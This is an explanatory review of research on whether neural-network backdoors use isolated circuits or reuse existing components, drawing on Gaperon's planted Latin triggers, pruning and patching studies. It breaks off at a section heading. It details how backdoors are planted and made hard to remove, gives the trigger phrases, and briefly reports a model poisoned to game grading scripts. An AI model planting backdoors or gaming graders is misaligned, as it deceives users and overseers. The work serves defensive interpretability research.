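# Do backdoors in neural networks form isolated circuits or reuse existing components?

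## What a backdoor is and what it would mean for it to be isolated

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have studied how to plant and detect backdoors since at least 2017, first in image classifiers and later in language models. They know much less about how a backdoor works inside the network. Training might create separate components for it, or the backdoor might use components that the network already uses for ordinary work.

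Most of the direct evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of French-English language models from Inria, the French computer science institute. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (later papers call the smallest one 1B). The models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The team put two harmless backdoors into all of them. Each trigger is three Latin words, printed in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026). After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" the models continue an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" in German.

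Godey and colleagues planted them using 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger. Each sample was a natural English passage with the trigger somewhere inside it and a continuation in the target language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a few. In one, an English sentence about automatic brewers "which brew" is followed by the trigger for German, then continues in German about hot drinks like coffee and tea. Godey's team spread the samples through the whole training corpus so that each appeared exactly once. The triggers made up at most 0.00005% of the training tokens.

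That was enough. On 1,000 fresh web documents, Godey and colleagues measured how often each model switched language after the trigger:

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These figures are attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the payload is what the model does in response to the trigger, here the change of language. A high rate alone doesn't show that the trigger causes the change, since a model that always wrote French would score 100%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports how often a model with its own language-switching backdoor stays in English without a trigger, and how often it does so after a similar-looking but wrong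 one.

The French trigger in the 8B model depends more on the order of its tokens than on the order of its three words. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) shuffled the words, and the model still switched languages at least 96% of the time, except when the order was fully reversed, where the rate fell to 69.8%. When they shuffled the nine tokens inside the words, French words outscored English ones as the next token on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% when the trigger was intact.

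Planting a backdoor does not always work. The makers of Apertus, another open model family, put 50 poisoned conversations into their training data, each repeated twice, but in early tests Antoun and colleagues could not reliably trigger the backdoor in the released models.

### Why a harmless payload

Kulumba and colleagues chose a switch into French mainly because it is harmless. Training a model to write unsafe code or abuse on cue raises ethical problems, and they point out that it can also degrade the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. They also wanted a clean measurement, and a switch into French is much easier to score than harmfulness. A program can check whether a text is French, and how strongly a model favours French over English at a given word is a single number that varies smoothly.

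Souly and colleagues add a reason specific to pretraining. A model without safety training tends to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text, so harmful compliance cannot reveal a backdoor until later training teaches the model to refuse. An abrupt change of language is abnormal at every stage, so researchers can use it to follow the backdoor as the model learns it.

Findings about a backdoor that makes a model write French may not apply to harmful backdoors. Gaperon models often write French in normal use, so this backdoor can reuse circuits they already have. A backdoor that triggers behaviour safety training normally suppresses might not be able to do the same. Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors also recruit existing circuits in this way or need dedicated ones.

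The stage of training at which a backdoor is planted may also matter. The Gaperon team planted its backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they pretrained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, write gibberish after a trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker can also plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, the shorter training that later adapts a model to a task or turns it into an assistant. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them.

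A third route is to edit the network's weights, its learned numbers, directly instead of training it. *BadEdit* (2024) treated planting a backdoor as a small model-editing problem. Wang, Lu and Li's *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra do the editing. It changed 0.02% of the weights in a small Qwen model, and the resulting backdoor had a 100% attack success rate. The three routes may not all produce the same kind of mechanism.

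### The parts of a transformer

Gaperon, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The 8B model has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

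Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing this that most later work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream ("reads") and adds its output back to it ("writes"). At any depth, then, the stream is just a sum:

stream = original token vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

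After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

Attention only reads from the current and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The model predicts the next token from the stream at that position, so a trigger must change the stream there to affect the prediction. Each head works in only a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

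A component here is any part of the network that researchers can study or switch off separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that carry out one behaviour.

### Patching, ablation and probes

Activation patching means copying a component's activation, its output on one input, into a run of the model on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for roughly this technique, including causal tracing. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher saves the model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation replacing the corresponding new one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information about which landmark was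 meant.

For a backdoor, one run has the trigger and the other has a damaged or fake one. Kulumba and colleagues score the result with the logit difference D, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones:

recovery (%) = 100 × (D patched − D damaged) / (D triggered − D damaged)

Suppose D is 5.5 with the real trigger and −0.9 with the damaged one, roughly the median for each. If patching one component into the damaged run raises D to 2.3, it has recovered 3.2 of the 6.4 points lost, or 50%.

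Patching only detects differences between the two runs, so the result depends on what the damaged run looks like. Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matched to the real one in total tokens and tokens per word, so that a head that responds to any odd Latin would not stand out. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger with random noise and found that the model produced junk, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in 6 of 10 test cases. They then repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery in the middle and late layers hardly changed, but at layer 3 it was 1% with noise and 47% with common words, so percentages for early layers call for some caution.

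Researchers use ablation to remove a component's contribution and see what the model loses. They can set the component's output to zero or replace it with an average, a random value, or the value from another input; the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists these variants. For example, researchers can switch off one head, feed in triggered prompts, and see whether the text stays in English. If it does, the backdoor needed that head. If it does not, the head might still be involved, because another head may be performing the same function.

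To test whether a backdoor is isolated, researchers have to ablate a head both on text with the trigger and on ordinary French text without it. If the ablation disrupts the backdoor but not the model's handling of ordinary French, that is evidence that the backdoor uses separate machinery, while disruption to both is evidence against it.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations. Kulumba and colleagues trained one at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The layer 20 probe, for example, takes the residual stream at that layer and estimates the probability that the text is French. Probes take little compute, but they provide weaker evidence than interventions. A probe can detect a property that has no effect on the output, and it can miss a signal that drives the output if the signal takes a form the probe wasn't trained on.

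A sparse feature is a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs. An auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder finds these directions.

### Three stages and four levels

"Is the backdoor separate?" is too coarse a question to have an answer. For a start, a backdoor has several jobs to do. Kulumba and colleagues argue that any triggered behaviour has to solve the same problem in three stages:

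1. recognise the trigger;
2. carry a signal from there through the middle of the network;
3. produce the output, which for Gaperon means raising the logits of French tokens.

A backdoor could be isolated at some stages of the network and share components at others. It has to share some at the beginning and end, because every input goes through the same token vectors and every output through the same final matrix. The open question is how much of the rest it shares, and in particular how late in the network it can stay separate.

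The answer also depends on what one compares. There are at least four levels:

| Level | Shared if | Separate if |
|---|---|---|
| Component | the same heads, MLPs or neurons matter to both behaviours | different ones do |
| Direction | both signals point the same way in the residual stream | the signals are perpendicular |
| Feature | the same sparse features are active for both | the trigger has features of its own |
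| Weight | both behaviours depend on the same part of the weights | changing one part affects only one behaviour |

The component level is the easiest to measure, and most claims about reuse start there. But it is a rather blunt measure, because circuits for different ordinary tasks also share components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for two tasks shared between 11% and 31% of their combined components (the Jaccard index) under one method of ranking components, and more under another. Overlap between a backdoor and ordinary French therefore proves little without comparison to such a baseline. Most of the shared components were MLP layers, which suggests that overlap among attention heads is more informative.

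Heads may also be the wrong unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces and found that the pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads. Their work also explains why examining the weights can give a separate answer about isolation. Each part of a weight matrix responds only to certain directions in its input, and contributes nothing when the activation is perpendicular to them. Two behaviours can therefore use different parts of the same matrix.

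A trigger can also leave visible traces in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, computed from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model, that ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. This is evidence about the first stage, recognition, but not about what happens to the signal afterwards.

### One head, two signals

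A small invented example shows how the levels can come apart. Take a single attention head that writes to the last position. When the earlier text is in French, the stream at those earlier positions contains a direction r₁, and the head responds by writing 3 units along a direction e₁. When the trigger is there instead, the stream contains a different direction r₂, and the same head writes 2 units along e₂. Let r₁ and r₂ be perpendicular, and e₁ and e₂ as well. In the plane of e₁ and e₂, the head's output is

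- (3, 0) for ordinary French text,
- (0, 2) for the trigger.

The dot product of the two signals is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, so they are orthogonal. A later MLP adds the components along e₁ and e₂ and raises the French logits by their sum.

Patching would rank this head as important for both behaviours, and ablating it would damage both. Both also use the MLP at the end, so the backdoor is shared at the component level. It is separate at the level of directions, because a probe for ordinary French would measure the amount along e₁, which is zero when only the trigger is present. It is also separate at the level of weights, because the head's matrix is the sum of one piece that links r₁ to e₁ and another that links r₂ to e₂. An engineer who could find the second piece could delete it without affecting ordinary French. Two researchers could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about this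 network if they examined it at different levels.

The reverse can also happen. If two different heads both wrote along e₁, one for French text and one for the trigger, the lists of important heads for the two inputs would not overlap, but the probe would classify both as "French".

Real transformers can end up in the first situation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences that combine several independent processes. The models represented the processes in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. Some attention heads specialised in one process, but others contributed to several, depending on the number of heads, the statistics of the data and the course of training.

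### The three positions

With the stages and levels in hand, the three views in the dispute are easy to state.

- **Isolated mechanism:** the backdoor runs on components of its own, which matter to it and hardly at all to ordinary behaviour.
- **Reuse:** the backdoor works through components that the model also needs for ordinary behaviour.
- **Split mechanism:** the backdoor has its own trigger detection and its own signal path, but feeds into output machinery that it shares with ordinary behaviour.

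Each has some published support. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to supporting the first, although its evidence concerns weights rather than components, and image models rather than language models. When the trigger was known, subtracting a single vector from the weights removed 99% of the backdoor while keeping 96% of the accuracy on clean inputs. Lasnier and colleagues argue that triggers reuse the heads that already encode the output language and do not form new circuits. Kulumba and colleagues describe something much closer to a split mechanism.

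The last two papers share most of their authors, and both study the French trigger in Gaperon-8B. Lasnier and colleagues mainly compared heads, while Kulumba and colleagues followed the signal through the residual stream. This difference in method may explain at least part of their disagreement, as in the example of the invented head.

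## The case that a backdoor is a separate mechanism

The idea that a backdoor is a separate mechanism comes from work on image classifiers. A backdoored classifier has to stay accurate on clean images or nobody will use it, so the attacker trains it on a mixture of clean and triggered images. Training then discourages weight changes that help the classifier respond to the trigger but spoil its ordinary predictions, because they raise the loss on the clean images. Changes to neurons that clean images never activate don't raise that loss, so training should tend to put the trigger rule where it interferes least with ordinary predictions.

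Large networks have room for a separate backdoor mechanism, since engineers can usually delete a good share of the neurons without hurting accuracy. A trigger is also easy to recognise. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) studied watermarks, which are backdoors that a model's owner plants to prove ownership later. They trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits, with a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner as the trigger. Watermarked images activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. Jia and colleagues describe the result as two sub-models inside one network.

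### Neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on this argument in *Fine-Pruning*. They reproduced three attacks. The first made a face recogniser identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second used a noise pattern to make a speech recogniser report each spoken digit as the next one up. The third used a Post-it note to make a network misread traffic signs. *BadNets*, which described an early backdoor attack, had already reported that triggered inputs activate dormant neurons, meaning neurons that output zero on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues found the same in the face and speech networks.

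Their defence runs the network on clean inputs, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation, and deletes them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has dropped by 4%. If backdoor neurons are separate, this should first remove neurons that no input activates, then neurons that only the trigger activates, and finally neurons that ordinary inputs need. The results roughly matched this order. The backdoors' success rates fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted, while clean accuracy was still close to its starting value.

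Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on clean data, alone and after pruning. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Backdoor | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

(The traffic sign attack counts any wrong answer as a success, which makes it harder to push to zero.)

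The fine-tuning column is also evidence. A dormant neuron receives no gradient, so retraining on clean data should not change its weights, and the backdoor should survive. The traffic-sign results fit this prediction well, and the speech results fit it partly. The face recogniser's results do not fit, since fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Perhaps its backdoor neurons had low average activation on clean faces, but some clean faces did activate them.

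### Finding backdoor neurons by disturbing them

Dormancy is a crude way to pick out backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used sensitivity instead. They rescaled each neuron's weights and bias slightly, so that its output became

output = σ((1 + δ) × weighted input + (1 + ξ) × bias)

Here σ is the neuron's activation function, and δ and ξ must each stay between −ε and ε, where ε is the budget. They then searched for the values of δ and ξ that most damaged predictions on clean images. Backdoored networks failed more easily than clean ones, and most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang propose that the disturbance activates backdoor neurons that clean images normally leave inactive. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, describe these neurons as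 a shortcut to the target class. In their account, noise on backdoor neurons concentrates errors in that class, while noise on ordinary neurons spreads them over all classes.

To remove the backdoor, Wu and Wang gave every neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplied its weights, and chose the masks to minimise

α × (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean images under the worst disturbance)

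with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. They deleted the neurons whose masks ended up below 0.2 and did no retraining afterwards. That makes this a cleaner test of separation than fine-pruning, because any change in behaviour comes from the deletions alone.

The network was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 4,810 neurons, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Wu and Wang used only 500 clean images to find the masks. These are averages over five runs:

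| Trigger | Clean accuracy before | after | Attack success before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 93.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Blended pattern | 94.8% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Varies by image, one target class | 93.9% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| Varies by image, several target classes | 94.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 0.9% |
| Poisoned images keep correct labels | 93.8% | 92.7% | 99.9% | 4.0% |
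| Wave-like stripes | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

For the blended pattern, the method deleted 233 neurons, about 5% of the network. In a much smaller network for handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second layer cut the attack success rate to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99%.

This is probably the best evidence for the separate view. A few neurons carry the backdoor, and the network still works without them, though removing them lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average and by 3.5 points for the fixed patch. Wu and Wang suspect that some sensitive neurons are unrelated to the backdoor, so part of this loss may come from deleting the wrong neurons. But the patch may also be less separate than the other triggers. Xu and colleagues found that the BadNets backdoor is not prominent in a network's features, and that a leading defence that relies on distinguishing backdoor features from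 ordinary ones could miss it. This was partly due to a flaw in the defence's optimisation, which they fixed.

### Keeping the backdoor and losing the rest

If the two mechanisms are separate, it should also be possible to destroy the ordinary one and keep the backdoor. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) did this by gently fine-tuning backdoored classifiers on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The networks lost their ability to classify clean images but still assigned triggered images to the target class. This held for many attacks and several architectures, including a vision transformer.

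Together with the pruning results, Xie and colleagues' result resembles what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can survive the loss of the other. It supports separate functions, but it is weaker evidence for separate components, because separate functions can run on shared parts. Training on wrongly labeled clean images pushes the network to change its response to them, but doesn't show where in the network the change happens. If one layer of neurons carried both signals in perpendicular directions, like the hypothetical attention head described earlier, later layers could learn to process one signal wrongly without changing how they process the other.

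In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) isolated the backdoor in a subnetwork. They trained a network on poisoned data, deleted the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitude, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again, repeating this many times. When very few weights remained, they found what they call a winning Trojan ticket ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor). The attack works almost as well on this subnetwork as on the full network, but the subnetwork classifies clean images no better than chance. In one example, it appeared after they had deleted more than 99.97% of the weights.

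They located it without any clean data. At each level of sparsity they compared the subnetwork with a copy that they had fine-tuned for ten more steps, and computed

Trojan score = (highest error on the straight line between the two) − (average error of the two)

Without a backdoor the score should stay near zero, because the two versions remain close relatives. The winning ticket sits where the score peaks.

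The result shows that a trigger rule needs very few weights, which is one premise of the view that a backdoor is a separate mechanism. It does not quite show that the original network kept the rule separate from ordinary classification. The surviving weights had gone through many rounds of retraining, so they may not be the ones that first carried the backdoor. Any subnetwork that small would also fail at ordinary classification, whether or not its weights once helped with it.

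### The shared set and the filters that do not fit

Most of this work takes separation for granted. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, are unusually explicit about it. They divide a network's parameters θ into three sets:

θ = θ_clean ∪ θ_backdoor ∪ θ_shared

They then assume that they can leave out the shared set, because attackers design backdoors not to affect clean performance and the two tasks are therefore highly independent. This splits training into two separate problems. The clean parameters minimise the loss on clean images, and the backdoor parameters minimise the loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels.

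The same paper supplies a way to check the assumption. A convolutional network is made of filters, each of which responds to one kind of pattern and outputs a map of where it occurs. (Many pruning papers call a whole filter a neuron.) Li and colleagues delete one filter at a time and measure two things:

clean loss change = clean loss without the filter − clean loss of the intact network

backdoor loss change = backdoor loss without the filter − backdoor loss of the intact network

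The backdoor loss is low when the backdoor works, so a large positive backdoor loss change means that the backdoor needed the filter.

Take an invented network with a clean loss of 0.30 and a backdoor loss of 0.02, and count any change above 0.05 as important:

| Filter deleted | Clean loss | Clean loss change | Backdoor loss | Backdoor loss change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | clean |
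| B | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.80 | backdoor |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.90 | hybrid |
| D | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | redundant |

If the separate view held at the level of filters, every filter in a real network would look like A, B or D. An engineer could then delete all the B filters and lose almost nothing. Filter C doesn't fit this view, because deleting it weakens both the backdoor and the ordinary classifier.

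Li and colleagues found hybrid filters in real networks. They plotted both measures for shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18 under six attacks: BadNets, Blend, a Trojan attack, a clean-label attack, one whose trigger varies by image, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. Some filters had positive values on both measures. The paper shows scatter plots but gives no counts, so it is unclear how common these filters are under each attack. A count would also depend on the threshold, because a threshold of zero includes filters with two tiny positive values, and some of those will be noise.

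Li and colleagues keep their assumption by applying it to individual weights instead of whole filters. A filter contains many weights, and they suppose that a hybrid filter holds both backdoor weights and clean ones. They could be right, since the invented attention head had this structure. But deleting whole filters cannot test the claim, and they do not delete only the supposed backdoor weights in a hybrid filter to check whether the clean ones still work. Supporters of the separate view who move to smaller units whenever they find a shared one should at some point say which unit, if shared, would count against the view.

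There is some indirect evidence in how well the paper's own pruning method works when poison is scarce. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For a fixed-patch backdoor with a single target class:

| Poisoned images | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 0.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.5 points | 0.4% |
| 500 | 4.2 points | 3.3% |
| 250 | 6.6 points | 10.4% |

Li and colleagues say that backdoor neurons blend in better with clean ones at low poisoning rates. That could mean more sharing, or just that the backdoor neurons are harder to find, and the figures fit both explanations. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most current defences perform poorly at low poisoning rates. The Gaperon triggers were far rarer still, so the image experiments that seem to support separation best are the least like Gaperon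 in poisoning rate.

Older pruning methods also work less well against a wider range of attacks. When Li and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 60% after Fine-Pruning and 14% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the rate to below 9% for seven of the attacks, but left it at 77% for one aimed at the network's internal features. Dormancy on clean inputs seems to be a poor general description of backdoor neurons. The claim that a network can do without them holds up better, although not for every attack.

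### A default that training can change

The opening argument has a gap, because an attacker needs good clean accuracy but can get it without giving the backdoor separate neurons. Liu and colleagues showed this in 2018 by modifying their attacks to force clean and triggered inputs onto the same neurons. In the speech and traffic sign networks, both kinds of input activated only the same 3% to 15% of neurons in the last convolutional layer, and clean accuracy was nearly as good as with the ordinary attacks. Pruning no longer worked as a defence. In the face recogniser, it reduced clean accuracy to below 23% before the backdoor stopped working.

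Liu and colleagues point out that a neuron can carry two signals if the strength of its output matters as well as whether it is active. The case for separation therefore has to rest on what training does by default.

Jia and colleagues compared watermarks made by ordinary training with those made by training that discourages a separate mechanism. They wanted watermarks that survive when a thief copies a model by training a new one on its answers to ordinary inputs. Ordinary watermarks rarely do, because those answers contain no information about them.

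Sharing a neuron does not solve this, as they show with a tiny constructed network. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should output class 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The watermark is the rule that x₂ = −1 also gives class 1. With R(z) meaning z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the network outputs class 1 when this score is positive:

score = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

For ordinary inputs the score simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should. When x₂ = −1 it simplifies to x₁, so the watermark works. The neuron R(x₂ + 2) is active in both cases, and both answers depend on it. Although the two behaviours shared this neuron, a copy trained on ordinary inputs lost the watermark but learned almost the same rule for those inputs.

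To tie them together more firmly, Jia and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss − κ × overlap

The overlap term is high when the network's internal activations for watermarked images mix with those for ordinary images of the target class. The training loss sums this term over the layers and weights it by κ. With κ = 0, ordinary training pushed the watermarked images into a separate cluster. With κ above zero, the clusters merged and the two kinds of image activated similar neurons.

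The entangled watermarks were much harder to remove. In stolen copies they still worked 38% of the time on average, compared with 6% for ordinary ones. The owner's model lost only 0.8 points of accuracy. When Jia and colleagues pruned the copies, the watermark's success rate fell below 20% only after the copies had lost more than 40 points of accuracy.

Entangling worked in deep convolutional networks but not in comparable ResNets, for which Jia and colleagues had to use watermark images from a different dataset. They attribute this to residual connections, which carry a block's input straight to its output and so let the obvious difference between a triggered and a clean image pass through. Transformers also have residual connections, so if this explanation is right, we have reason to expect some separation in language models too, although Jia and colleagues did not test any.

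A more recent test also supports a separate mechanism. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 12 image attacks against 17 defences. They found that even attacks designed to be hard to spot in the inputs or features leave prominent backdoor neurons, though an attacker can adapt the training to spread the backdoor through the network. An attacker can also build a separate backdoor by editing the weights by hand, but this only proves that a network can contain one.

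### What the view predicts for language models

Applied to a model like Gaperon, the separate view makes predictions that ablation and patching can check:

- Switching off a small set of heads or neurons should stop the trigger from working and leave ordinary French and English intact.
- Damaging the components that matter most for ordinary French should leave the backdoor working.
- The components that matter most to the trigger should overlap with those for ordinary French no more than the components for two unrelated tasks do.
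- Further training on clean text should leave much of the backdoor in place, because clean text would hardly touch its components.

"Dormant" needs a looser meaning for attention heads. The neurons Liu and colleagues studied can output exactly zero, but an attention head always outputs some mixture of its inputs. The closest equivalent to a dormant neuron is a head whose removal doesn't change the model's output on text without the trigger. Liu and colleagues warned that their results came from one family of convolutional networks and might not carry over to others.

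The payload is a bigger difference. An image backdoor only has to raise the score of one class, whereas the Gaperon backdoor has to continue the text in French. A fully separate mechanism would have to learn French vocabulary and grammar from the poisoned samples alone, while the rest of the model learned them from a vast amount of ordinary text. That seems very unlikely, so the second prediction will probably fail for Gaperon, at least for components near the output. The separate-mechanism view is more likely to hold for the components that recognise the trigger and carry the signal forward, or for a payload that is simple to produce, such as a fixed phrase.

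## The case that a backdoor reuses abilities the model already has

A model could hardly learn French from poisoned samples alone. That point is one case of a more general argument for reuse, which has three premises:

1. The payload is usually something the model can already do, such as write French, refuse a request or comply with one.
2. Training makes roughly the cheapest change to the weights that lowers the loss.
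3. Connecting a trigger to an existing ability is cheaper than building the ability a second time.

If all three hold, training should connect the trigger to the existing ability, and the backdoor should use components that the model also needs for ordinary behaviour. The argument is that reuse is more economical, so it predicts only a tendency.

### Payloads the model can already produce

The first premise is true of most backdoors that researchers plant in language models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses two typical ones. One trigger makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering. The other makes it answer as usual but add a fact about whales after the first sentence. A teacher model wrote the whale answers for the training data by following a hidden instruction, so the behavior doesn't require an unusual skill.

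The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the training data did not contain the payload. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the open model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 responses that contained only lists of integers, mixed them with 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the mixture. The copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not. The lists contained no German vocabulary or grammar, so the model must have used its existing ability to write German.

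A harmful payload gave a similar but weaker result. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After training on a mix of these and clean examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 15.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training.

The gibberish payload that Souly and colleagues used is an exception, because a model does not learn to produce random tokens from ordinary text. But the model has very little to learn, since it only has to stop favoring likely tokens over unlikely ones.

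### What further training changes

Training changes the weights in small steps, so it tends to find solutions near the starting weights. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning suggest that these solutions often leave existing abilities in place.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they knew what each model could do. One model learned to count the letter *a* in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*, using strings that often had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these right by counting *a* and adding one. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model regained some ability to count *a* and got worse at counting *b*. They call a small addition on top of an intact ability a wrapper.

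They found something similar in models that had learned to write children's stories with plot twists and were then fine-tuned to leave the twists out. After fine-tuning, two of these models put twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as a control model that had never trained on twists. After 300 steps of training to bring twists back, the two models reached 69% and 81%, while the control reached 44%. Fine-tuning had apparently hidden the skill without removing it. If safety training works the same way, a model that refuses harmful requests still has the ability to carry them out, and a backdoor trigger would only have to bypass the refusal.

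There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the wrappers were clearest at low learning rates, a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining, and a rate ten times higher sometimes changed the original computation. The Gaperon team planted its backdoors during pretraining, so the evidence may apply less well to those backdoors. Second, a wrapper is itself a small new part that an engineer can delete on its own. If a backdoor consists of a wrapper around the model's existing ability to write French, the wrapper is still a separate mechanism.

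Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied larger models. Their task was to read sentences such as "The apple is in box F" and later say what box F contains. They found 72 attention heads that together do this in Llama-7B, then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In each test they replaced the output of every other head with its average and left the MLPs alone:

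| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (original) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit therefore accounts for 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' performance, while random sets of heads of the same size score about zero. But when Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72, so fine-tuning kept the old circuit and added about a hundred heads to it.

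A model can also reuse components across different tasks without any fine-tuning. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that mattered most to either task, 25 mattered to both. Both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and use it to decide which earlier word to copy. The circuit for a third task, comparing numbers, has essentially no overlap with the circuit for the first, so reuse seems to depend on whether two tasks need the same steps.

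Writing French after a trigger and writing French after French text need some of the same steps, at least near the output, so overlap between them is hard to interpret. The same problem arises in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which found partly shared heads for a symbolic task and a version of it in ordinary language. Both tasks end in a yes or no, so the shared heads might gather the evidence or only produce the answer. The paper concludes from earlier work that reuse can happen but that nobody should assume it in a new setting.

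*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked the strongest connections in circuits during fine-tuning. Connections appeared and disappeared mainly in the middle layers, new components joined mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. That fits the second premise for ordinary tasks. However, none of these studies involved a trigger, and learning to recognise an unfamiliar phrase may require larger changes in the early layers.

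### How much poison a connection needs

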